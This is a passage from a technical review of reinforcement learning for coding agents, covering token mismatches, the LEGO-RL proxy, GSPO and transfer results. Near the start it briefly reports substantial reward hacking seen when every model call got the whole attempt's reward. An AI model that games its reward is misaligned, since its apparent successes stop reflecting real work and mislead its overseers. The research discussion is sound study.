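The command is the same, but the extra spaces change the tokens, so no single sequence of tokens is right for both turns. The spaced version contains tokens that the model never generated in the first turn. The compact version matches the first turn, but the model's prompt contained the spaced version when it generated its second action. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) gives a similar example.

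This distorts the ratio that GRPO uses to limit its updates. Suppose the first token of the second action had a probability of 0.50 when the model chose it. If the trainer recomputes the probability from the wrong text and gets 0.35, the ratio is 0.70, although it should be 1 before any update. If the attempt failed, the clip would then cancel the penalty for that token, as if training had already discouraged it enough. A few spaces will usually have a smaller effect, but agents also make larger changes to the history:

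- The server may split the same word differently. In vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, the model writes "HAVING" as H + AVING, and the trainer later reads it as HAV + ING.
- The program that reads tool calls may repair a malformed one. The transcript then hides the model's mistake, so training can't correct it.
- The default message formats of Qwen3 and Kimi K2 delete the model's reasoning from before the latest user message. Some agents send terminal output or error notices as user messages, which erases reasoning in the middle of an attempt.
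- Claude Code and Codex replace dozens of earlier turns with a short summary when the conversation gets too long. This is called compaction.
- An agent may start a sub-agent, a separate conversation for part of the task, and keep only a summary of its work.

One remedy is to treat every model call as a separate training example, with exactly the prompt that the model received. This avoids the mismatch, but each example repeats most of the conversation before it. Xu and colleagues compared this method with joining the calls that continue the same conversation. Over three training steps, joining reduced the number of examples from 1,185 to 218 and the time from 189.5 to 35.2 minutes. They also saw substantial reward hacking when every separate call received the reward of the whole attempt, and they attribute this to poorly assigned credit.

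When an agent has rewritten its history, Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) recommends treating everything up to the last rewrite as a prompt and training only on what follows. But if the agent compacts its history several times, this may leave only a few hundred tokens to train on out of tens of thousands.

### How LEGO-RL records an attempt

*LEGO-RL*, published in August 2026 by researchers at Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, keeps the agent's own program and intercepts its calls to the model. An attempt goes through these steps:

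1. A new container starts with the repository and the unmodified agent. A small adapter directs the agent's model calls to a proxy, a program that passes messages between the agent and the model server.
2. The proxy records the tokens the model writes and their probabilities.
3. On each later call, the proxy compares the conversation with its own record and matches the messages.
4. When the agent finishes, the grading script computes the test-based reward.
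5. The trainer recomputes the probabilities of the recorded tokens and updates the model.

The proxy matches instructions, user messages and tool results only if they are identical to the earlier versions. Tool calls need only the same identifier and function name. In the bookkeeping example, the proxy would therefore match the reformatted search command to the original and keep the model's original tokens. The trainer doesn't train on text that the agent wrote or changed, but can use it as context. If the proxy can't match part of the history reliably, it excludes that part.

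In Claude Code, matching by identifier resolved 207 of 222 apparent mismatches without changing the recorded tokens. Histories that the agent had compacted or cut were still excluded. The model therefore learns least from attempts in which the agent had to summarise its earlier work, although long tasks may require that skill.

The proxy also keeps a sub-agent's calls separate from the main conversation. Before this change, the two were mixed in 6.3% of cases. A later check found no mixing in 27 attempts, but a sample that small would miss the problem about one time in six if it still affected 6.3% of attempts.

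These experiments use Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. Small numerical differences between the server and the trainer can send the same token to different experts and so give it different probabilities. *LEGO-RL* therefore records the experts used for each token and makes the trainer reuse them, a technique called routing replay.

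Replay raised the correlation between the recorded and recomputed probabilities from 0.9946 to 0.9993. In an early version, a bug gave each token its neighbour's experts, which lowered the correlation to 0.7503. Another bug left most routing decisions unrecorded, so replay covered only 24% of them. Neither bug stopped the program, so the team found them only by checking the recorded decisions.

In the main runs, the median correlation was at least 0.998 for each of the three agents, so the trainer closely reproduced the model's behaviour on the tokens that the proxy kept. The correlation doesn't measure what was lost with the excluded parts.

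### Slow attempts and broken containers

In the OpenHands SDK runs, an average attempt took about 15 minutes, and the agent's own work accounted for 91% of that time. The team therefore ran attempts and updates asynchronously, so new attempts could start before the slowest ones finished. The model that made an attempt could be at most one version behind the model being updated. If an update arrived during an attempt, the system continued the partial attempt.

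In 7.5 hours, asynchronous training completed seven steps and synchronous training completed three. The GPUs in the synchronous run were slower at updating the model, and after correcting for this, the team estimates that a step takes 1.0 hour with asynchronous training and 1.9 hours with synchronous training. The trainer still spent 41% of its time waiting for attempts in OpenHands SDK and 66% in Claude Code.

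Much like SWE-Master, the team gave no weight in the update to attempts that ended because a container or network connection failed. This excluded 2.4% of attempts in OpenHands SDK, 6.4% in OpenCode and 7.1% in Claude Code. Unlike DeepSWE, the team kept the test result for attempts that reached the turn or token limit.

However, attempts were also excluded for running out of time, the most common reason in Claude Code. A slow server can cause a timeout, but so can a model that keeps repeating a long test run. In the second case, excluding the attempt removes a penalty that the model should have received.

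Failures in the surrounding software can also look like failures of learning. In one test run, all 1,024 attempts stopped after a single turn because the program that reads tool calls was incompatible with the model's format. In another, the validation score fell from 55.6% to 15.0% because most attempts failed during setup, before reaching the tests. Training did collapse in a third run, which used the older Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model began writing its commands as ordinary text instead of tool calls, so the agent executed nothing, and the average attempt shrank from 19 turns to one.

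### One ratio for the whole attempt

*LEGO-RL* trains with group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a method that Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*. In the notation used earlier for GRPO, the objective for one task is:

```
J(θ) = (1/G) Σ_i w_i min( s_i × A_i , clip(s_i, 1-ε_low, 1+ε_high) × A_i )

s_i  = ( r_i1 × r_i2 × ... × r_iL )^(1/L)
```

L is the number of tokens the model wrote in attempt i, and w_i is 0 if the attempt failed because of infrastructure and 1 otherwise. The advantage A_i is the same as in standard GRPO. GRPO calculates and clips a separate ratio for each token, whereas GSPO combines them into one average ratio, s_i, and clips the whole attempt.

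If a passing attempt has three tokens with ratios of 1.5, 0.9 and 0.8, GRPO with the usual limit of 1.2 stops raising the probability of the first token but continues to raise the other two. GSPO multiplies the ratios to get 1.08 and takes the cube root, 1.026. It then gives all three tokens the same weight, or no weight if 1.026 is above GSPO's limit.

The limits have to be very narrow because an average over thousands of tokens changes little. *LEGO-RL* uses 0.9997 and 1.0004. Over a 40,000-token attempt, a ratio of 1.0004 means the exact sequence has become almost nine million times as likely.

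*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GSPO uses one ratio for the whole attempt because the reward applies to the whole attempt. Averaging also reduces the influence of a few badly estimated token probabilities. GSPO does not separate useful steps from useless ones, and *HISPO* (2026) criticises it for treating a whole response as a single unit.

Qwen's announcement reports that GSPO trained a mixture-of-experts model more efficiently than GRPO and made routing replay unnecessary. The tests covered mathematics and programming contests, not repository repair. *LEGO-RL* uses GSPO and replay together, but its replay experiments measure how well the probabilities agree, not whether adding replay to GSPO improves the agent's score.

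It is also unclear why GSPO succeeds. In mathematics experiments, *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared versions with and without the ratio as a weight, both of which clipped whole responses. Their learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that the clipping matters more than the weighting.

### What training in each agent achieved

*LEGO-RL* trained three copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one in each agent, on the same 2,699 tasks from OpenSWE. Each run lasted 126 steps and made eight attempts at each of 64 tasks per step, for a total of about 64,500 attempts. The table also includes a newer Qwen model and KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, which another team trained from that model. All scores are for SWE-bench Verified.

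| Model | OpenHands SDK | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, before training | 64.0% | 62.4% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, trained in the same agent | 70.4% | 68.2% | 66.6% |
| Gain (points) | 6.4 | 5.8 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 67.4% | 63.4% | 60.6% |
| KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev | 67.0% | 66.8% | 64.8% |

The model improved in all three agents, which is good evidence that the method works. The size of the gains is less certain, because the team trained only once per agent and reported the highest score from repeated tests on SWE-bench Verified during training. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. In OpenHands SDK, the score rose from 63.8% in the first of 26 tests to 68.6% in the last.

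The comparison does not show that a model must be trained in the agent people will use. The team did not, for example, take the model trained in Claude Code and test it in OpenCode, or compare it with a model trained in a simplified copy of Claude Code. The team sees KAT-Coder's results as a sign that performance depends on the agent. KAT-Coder beat Qwen3.6 by 3.4 points in Claude Code, the agent in which its developers report results, but trailed it by 0.4 points in OpenHands SDK. However, its largest gain over Qwen3.6, 4.2 points, was in OpenCode, so its developers' choice of agent does not fully explain the pattern.

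The choice of tasks also mattered. The team began with 36,884 candidates and removed those that were unsuitable or that it could not run and grade reliably. It then had Qwen3.6-27B attempt each remaining task four times in OpenHands SDK and kept the tasks the model solved one to three times.

To test this filter, the team trained on separate sets of 951 tasks. With a sample of the filtered tasks, the score averaged 67.1% after the early part of training. With unfiltered tasks, the model did not improve, because the screening model had never solved 73% of them and had always solved another 13%. These scores needed a correction for attempts lost to software failures, which had lowered the results by 0.6 to 5.2 points. Without it, an unreliable container could have made a training set look bad.

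### Other ways to connect an agent to a trainer

Many frameworks require developers to rewrite the agent so that the training program controls it. In an example from *MOLT* (2026), the framework generates the model's output and passes it to a function called `step`, which returns the reward and whether the task is over. The framework has a record of every token because it generates the output itself. But a full coding agent has its own rules for tools, memory and stopping, which developers have to fit into this interface.

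SkyRL-Agent takes this approach. Xu and colleagues consider it efficient once a task and an agent fit its format, but each new agent needs its own integration. The general training framework verl also generates the attempts within its own pipeline. *LEGO-RL* uses verl for its updates and surrounds it with the proxy and containers, so a team can keep an existing trainer and still run an unmodified agent.

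Polar, the system by Xu and colleagues, also uses a proxy. It accepts requests in Anthropic, OpenAI and Google formats and converts them for a local model server. It joins two calls only if the second prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as the first. It starts a new training example after a compaction or for a sub-agent. Polar can therefore train on work that *LEGO-RL* leaves out, but it has to set how much of the final reward each piece receives.

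Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with ordinary GRPO on 293 SWE-Gym tasks, separately in each of four agents:

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified before training | After training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |

The researchers attribute the large gain in Codex to its unfamiliar tool formats. When running in other agents, the model could already repair many of these bugs, so most of the gain probably came from learning to operate Codex rather than from improving at programming. In Qwen Code, which already suited the model, the gain was 0.6 points, or three tasks.

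*OpenForgeRL* combines a proxy with remote containers, but it has trained agents for office tasks, browsers and desktop programs rather than repository repair. It keeps each prompt and response as a separate example, gives every example from an attempt that attempt's final reward, and compares the average reward of whole attempts. *OpenForgeRL* limits attempts by time because Codex offers no limit on turns and agents count turns differently. It discards every attempt that runs out of time or crashes.

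ROLL, a trainer, and ROCK, a container manager, are designed to work with iFlow, a command-line agent from the same developers. *LEGO-RL* describes this design as keeping training and use consistent because one team controls every part. The approach suits a company with its own agent, but it can't help someone who wants to train a model for Claude Code.

These designs are not always clearly distinct. *MOLT* also provides an address where an existing agent can send its model calls, and rLLM, the framework behind DeepSWE, can record tokens through a similar gateway. *LEGO-RL*'s comparison table lists rLLM as able to train unmodified agents, but Xu and colleagues' table lists it as unable to. The two teams cite versions of rLLM from different years, so it may have changed in between.

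Each table comes from a system's own developers and gives full marks only to their system. The *LEGO-RL* table also conflicts with the paper's text. The table marks two other frameworks, slime and AReaL, as supporting unmodified agents, but the text groups them with frameworks that require changes to the agent. Neither team trained the same model on the same tasks with several frameworks, so the published scores don't show which framework trains better agents.

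## What trained agents do differently, and how far it carries over

A benchmark score measures how many bugs an agent repairs, but not how training changed the way it works. Researchers have studied these changes by counting actions in trajectories from before and after training, and by reading individual ones. Counts are stronger evidence, because a few chosen examples can illustrate almost any habit.

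### Loops and unchanged code after distillation

SWE-Gym's agents learned by imitating stronger models. Pan and colleagues counted an attempt as stuck in a loop if the agent repeated the same action three times in a row. The table compares the Qwen 2.5 Coder models' results on SWE-bench Verified before and after this training. The last column is the share of tasks solved divided by the share of attempts that changed any code.

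| Model | Stuck in a loop | Code left unchanged | Average turns | Tasks solved | Success when the code changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 39.6% → 21.0% | 45.8% → 33.8% | 21.9 → 35.3 | 1.8% → 10.6% | 3% → 16% |
| 14 billion parameters | 32.1% → 21.3% | 44.9% → 14.5% | 25.5 → 30.1 | 4.0% → 16.4% | 7% → 19% |
| 32 billion parameters | 29.4% → 23.8% | 9.5% → 13.8% | 24.6 → 31.6 | 7.0% → 20.6% | 8% → 24% |

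Loops became less common in all three models, except that the largest model's loops rose slightly on SWE-bench Lite, from 16.7% to 18.1%. The largest model also left the code unchanged more often than before. It still solved almost three times as many tasks on SWE-bench Verified, because the patches it wrote were about three times as likely to be correct. By contrast, the models that trained on their own successes in MoatlessTools wrote patches more often, but the patches were no better.

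Distillation did not eliminate repetition. SWE-smith's 32-billion-parameter model used the same command at least ten times in a row in more than 25% of attempts, compared with less than 4% for its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Yang and colleagues ignored the commands' arguments in this count, so paging through a long file also counts as repetition. Attempts with a sequence of ten had an 89% chance of failure. Simple changes to the scaffold reduced the repetition but did not increase the number of tasks solved, so the repetition may be mostly a sign that the agent is already stuck.

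The student was much closer to its teacher, Claude, in how reliably it stopped with a correct patch. When it submitted a patch on its own, the patch was correct 60% of the time, compared with 63% for Claude.

### Exploring and checking after reinforcement learning

According to Together AI, DeepSWE learned during reinforcement learning to think of unusual inputs after a repair and to look for existing tests that the patch might break. In the bookkeeping library, such an agent would fix "-0.50", try " -0.50" with a space in front, and then run the existing test for " -3.50". The team also says the agent uses about 2,000 tokens on a step when working out the cause of a bug, but only 100 to 200 on simple steps such as searching for a term.

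Together AI presents these as anecdotes and doesn't report how often Qwen3-32B did the same things before training. It did measure two related changes in a training run that masked unfinished attempts. The average response became shorter while the number of steps rose, so the model wrote less per step. This could mean that the agent saved its reasoning for hard steps, or that it reasoned less at every step.

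*CodeMidas* provides better evidence of a change in habits, because it compares average behaviour early and late in reinforcement learning. Late in training, the agents read and searched more before their first edit and ran a wider variety of checks after their last one. More of the code they wrote had already appeared in their reasoning. The increase in reading and searching appeared on each of three benchmarks, but the variety of checks increased on only some of them.

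*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares a distilled model before and after reinforcement learning on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with three attempts per task. The model was already wordy, and reinforcement learning made it more exploratory, although it learned to work more concisely on a sizeable minority of tasks.

These counts don't show that the extra exploration caused the extra repairs. GRPO gives every step of a passing attempt the same credit, so it can reinforce harmless habits along with useful ones. In the SWE-MILE experiments, ordinary GRPO made attempts much longer, while the version with milestone credit scored higher with almost no increase in length. So longer attempts can be a side effect of how a team assigns credit.

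### From bug repair to mathematics

SWE-RL trained its model on only one task, editing files already in the prompt. Wei and colleagues then tested it on other kinds of problems, alongside the starting model (Llama 3.3 70B) and a copy of the starting model they had trained by supervised learning.

| Test | Starting model | Supervised learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing functions (HumanEval+) | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
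| Using libraries, from instructions (BigCodeBench-Hard) | 28.4 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| Using libraries, by completing code (BigCodeBench-Hard) | 29.1 | 24.3 | 29.1 |
| Predicting a program's input (CRUXEval) | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| Mathematics, strict format (MATH) | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics, lenient format (MATH) | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
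| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

Wei and colleagues report improvement on five kinds of task, but scores on one of them, using libraries, did not change. The gain in mathematics also depends on the scoring. The strict version accepts an answer only after the word "Answer:", and only the model trained by reinforcement learning consistently followed the instruction to use that format. When the researchers also accepted boxed answers, that model's gain shrank from 10.5 points to 2.8, and the supervised copy's loss of 9.2 points became a small gain.

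Apart from gains that come from a change in answer format, the model improved most at predicting what code does. The supervised copy achieved nearly all of the improvement on program outputs, so reinforcement learning may not have been necessary for that gain. The clearest advantage of reinforcement learning in this table is that the model's other skills did not decline. The supervised copy got worse at writing functions and using libraries, even though its training data included general coding and dialogue examples to prevent this.

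Much of the improvement in repair itself must also come from writing edits in a format that a program can apply. When given the right files, Llama 3.3 wrote a correctly formatted edit only 12.2% of the time and fixed 5.4% of the issues. After reinforcement learning, these figures rose to 95.6% and 34.8%. The success rate among correctly formatted edits fell from 44% to 36%, but this doesn't mean that the starting model was better at repair, since it may have managed the format mainly on easier issues. Formatting doesn't explain the trained model's lead over the supervised copy, which formatted 96.2% of its edits correctly but still fixed fewer issues.

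The researchers also show passages in which the trained model questions an assumption, considers another approach or divides a problem into parts. They call these "aha moments", but they chose which passages to show and did not count how often the starting model reasoned the same way.

### Unfamiliar repositories and languages

An agent can become better at one project without losing much elsewhere. Yang and colleagues injected bugs into SymPy, collected 700 successful trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and trained models on them. They tested the models on 22 later SymPy issues from SWE-bench Verified. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on SymPy solved 21.2%, compared with 13.6% for one trained on 700 trajectories from 100 repositories. Further training on SymPy raised SWE-smith's 32-billion-parameter model from 33.3% to 42.4%.

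Both specialists lost only a little general performance, but the evidence for their advantage is weak. The percentages are consistent with three attempts at each issue, which would make the gains five and six extra successes out of 66 attempts. Both models learned by distillation, so the experiment doesn't show whether reinforcement learning on one project would cause a similarly small loss.

There is even less evidence about other programming languages. Yang and colleagues created SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine languages other than Python, partly to test whether training on Python carries over. Chen and colleagues' SWE-Universe model scored higher on this benchmark after training, but most of its training tasks were in languages other than Python, so the result shows that reinforcement learning can work outside Python without measuring transfer. Measuring transfer would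 require training on Python alone and reporting scores in each other language before and after.

### From one agent benchmark to another

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) tested a much stronger starting model on a wider range of work in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 expert-written tasks. In 1,000 of these, the agent had to make a requested change to a real repository, and in the other 700 it had to produce a particular result in a command-line environment. They used GSPO for one pass through the tasks, with no supervised stage, and updated only a small set of added weights.

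The reward was the share of hidden checks that the agent's work passed, so passing three of 12 earned 0.25. Breaking any Pass-to-Pass test reduced the reward to 0.

The table shows results from a single run of each benchmark. The DeepSWE benchmark, which is unrelated to Together AI's agent of the same name, tests agents on adding new features across 91 repositories and five languages. SWE-Marathon tests them on building complete systems, which can take an agent hours.

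| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffold | Before | After | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | mini-swe-agent | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 (-0.2 to 9.7) |
| DeepSWE benchmark | 113 | mini-swe-agent | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 (-0.2 to 24.4) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | Terminus 2 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 (1.8 to 26.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | mini-swe-agent | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 (2.5 to 20.8) |
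| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | mini-swe-agent | 0.0% | 7.6% | 7.6 (0.6 to 16.5) |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | Claude Code | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 (-3.2 to 42.3) |

Three of the six intervals include zero, so those gains could be chance if taken alone. Together, the results are much more convincing. Mehta and colleagues estimate an overall gain of 7 points, with an interval from 3 to 11. Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of Terminal-Bench 3, so they counted the two as one benchmark. The improvement also holds on the three independent benchmarks that appeared after the team had collected its training data. Those benchmarks can't have influenced the choice of training tasks.

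Transfer to a new scaffold is less certain. Training used a simple shell-based agent similar to mini-swe-agent, so only Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Marathon tested the model in a different scaffold. On SWE-Marathon, the trained model solved four more of the 20 tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the starting model's score came from another organisation's runs, so differences in the test setup may account for part of the gain. On the DeepSWE benchmark, the starting model's published score differed by 4.5 points from the score in the team's own run.

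Training also reduced the model's median number of steps, from 150 to 98 on the DeepSWE benchmark and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. The SWE-Gym and DeepSWE agents took more steps after training, but they started from much weaker models, some of which often gave up or kept repeating the same actions. An agent that already takes 150 steps has more to gain from working efficiently.

To find out what training had changed, the researchers looked at the 83 DeepSWE benchmark tasks that the starting model had failed in their own run. Half of these failed attempts passed at least 86% of the tests for the requested feature, and 84% of the attempts broke nothing that had worked before. Most failures were therefore nearly finished. In one, the task listed 20 requirements, including two methods on a particular object. The starting model wrote both as separate functions and failed 16 of 137 tests.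 The trained model put the methods on the object and passed every test.

Mehta and colleagues conclude from such pairs that the model learned to finish its work. It kept track of every requirement, tested its work against those requirements rather than against what it had built, protected existing features, and found independent ways to check its results. For example, when a task required a decompression program, it first wrote a compressor to produce test files.

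The count of near misses covers every failed attempt, but the four habits come from selected pairs, mostly on tasks that the starting model failed and the trained model solved. The trained model was therefore bound to look more careful in them, and the researchers don't report how often it still dropped a requirement elsewhere. They link each habit to a feature of their tasks or reward, but they didn't train a comparison model with ordinary tasks or a pass-or-fail reward. All three researchers work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks.

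### New skills or greater reliability

Reinforcement learning might teach an agent to solve bugs it could not solve before, or it might make the agent more reliable on bugs it could already solve occasionally. Mehta and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which argues that much of the gain on reasoning problems comes from greater reliability. If training mainly improves reliability, the starting model should catch up to the trained agent when given enough attempts, so training would raise Pass@1 but hardly change Pass@k when k is large.

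By contrast, Zhai (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, found that for agents that use tools to look up information, the trained agent's lead over the starting model grew with the number of attempts. Zhai also found that training favoured whichever of the model's existing strategies more often led to a correct answer, and that most of the improvement was in how the agent used what it found, not in what it searched for.

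Few studies of repository repair report both measures before and after reinforcement learning. The "before" figures in the table are for agents that had completed a first stage of supervised training, so the comparison covers reinforcement learning alone.

| Study and test | k | Pass@1 | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golubev and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 10 | 20.5% → 39.0% | 43.0% → 58.4% |
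| Golubev and colleagues, SWE-rebench, May 2025 | 10 | 22.5% → 35.0% | 45.0% → 52.5% |
| Golubev and colleagues, SWE-rebench, June 2025 | 10 | 21.0% → 31.7% | 43.9% → 53.7% |
| Mohsin and colleagues, 270 held-out issues | 8 | 35.2% → 43.0% | 51.1% → 60.7% |

Pass@k rose in every row, so the gains did not come only from solving the same tasks more consistently. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent trained by Golubev and colleagues solved 77 more tasks at least once in ten attempts. Part of that gain may come from the final model's longer context and higher turn limit. But Pass@10 had already risen to 54.6% after the first stage of reinforcement learning, which kept the context length the same.

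The supervised stage had also raised Pass@10, from 31.0% to 43.0%. Much of that rise may have come from bugs the model could already have fixed if it had formatted its commands correctly.

Ten attempts are too few to show that a skill is new. Suppose a repair takes 20 steps, and the agent gets each one right 80% of the time. It completes the repair in about 1% of attempts, and Pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, is 11%. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the agent completes the repair in 36% of attempts, and Pass@10 is 99%. The agent has only become more reliable at steps it could already do, though it seems to have gained a new ability. The untrained agent would need about 400 attempts to reach the same 99%. For long tasks, new skill and greater reliability are therefore less opposed as explanations than they seem, and a developer who runs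 only ten attempts would see no difference between them.

Other results point more towards a gain in reliability. During *LEGO-RL*'s training, the share of tasks the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 83.2% to 87.9%, while the share it solved in all eight rose from 28.3% to 39.4%. The model trained on each of these tasks about three times, so the later figures partly reflect practice on the same problems.

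In SWE-Master, reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score by 3.6 points. When Song and colleagues used eight attempts per task, it raised the score by only 0.6 points, from 70.2% to 70.8%. The comparison is imperfect because the eight-attempt score can also depend on how well the system chooses among its attempts. SWE-Master had also already learned a great deal from stronger teacher models, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

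For several well-known agents, the published figures don't show whether training made new tasks solvable or only made success more likely. Together AI reports Pass@16 for DeepSWE but not for Qwen3-32B before training. *Agent-RLVR* (2025) raised a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from 9.4% to 22.4% on SWE-bench Verified, but its results for up to 32 attempts compare two trained versions, one of which received guidance during training. Mehta and colleagues ran each benchmark only once. Their starting model solved none of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4 and their trained model solved five, but a single run can't show whether the starting model could have solved those five with more attempts.
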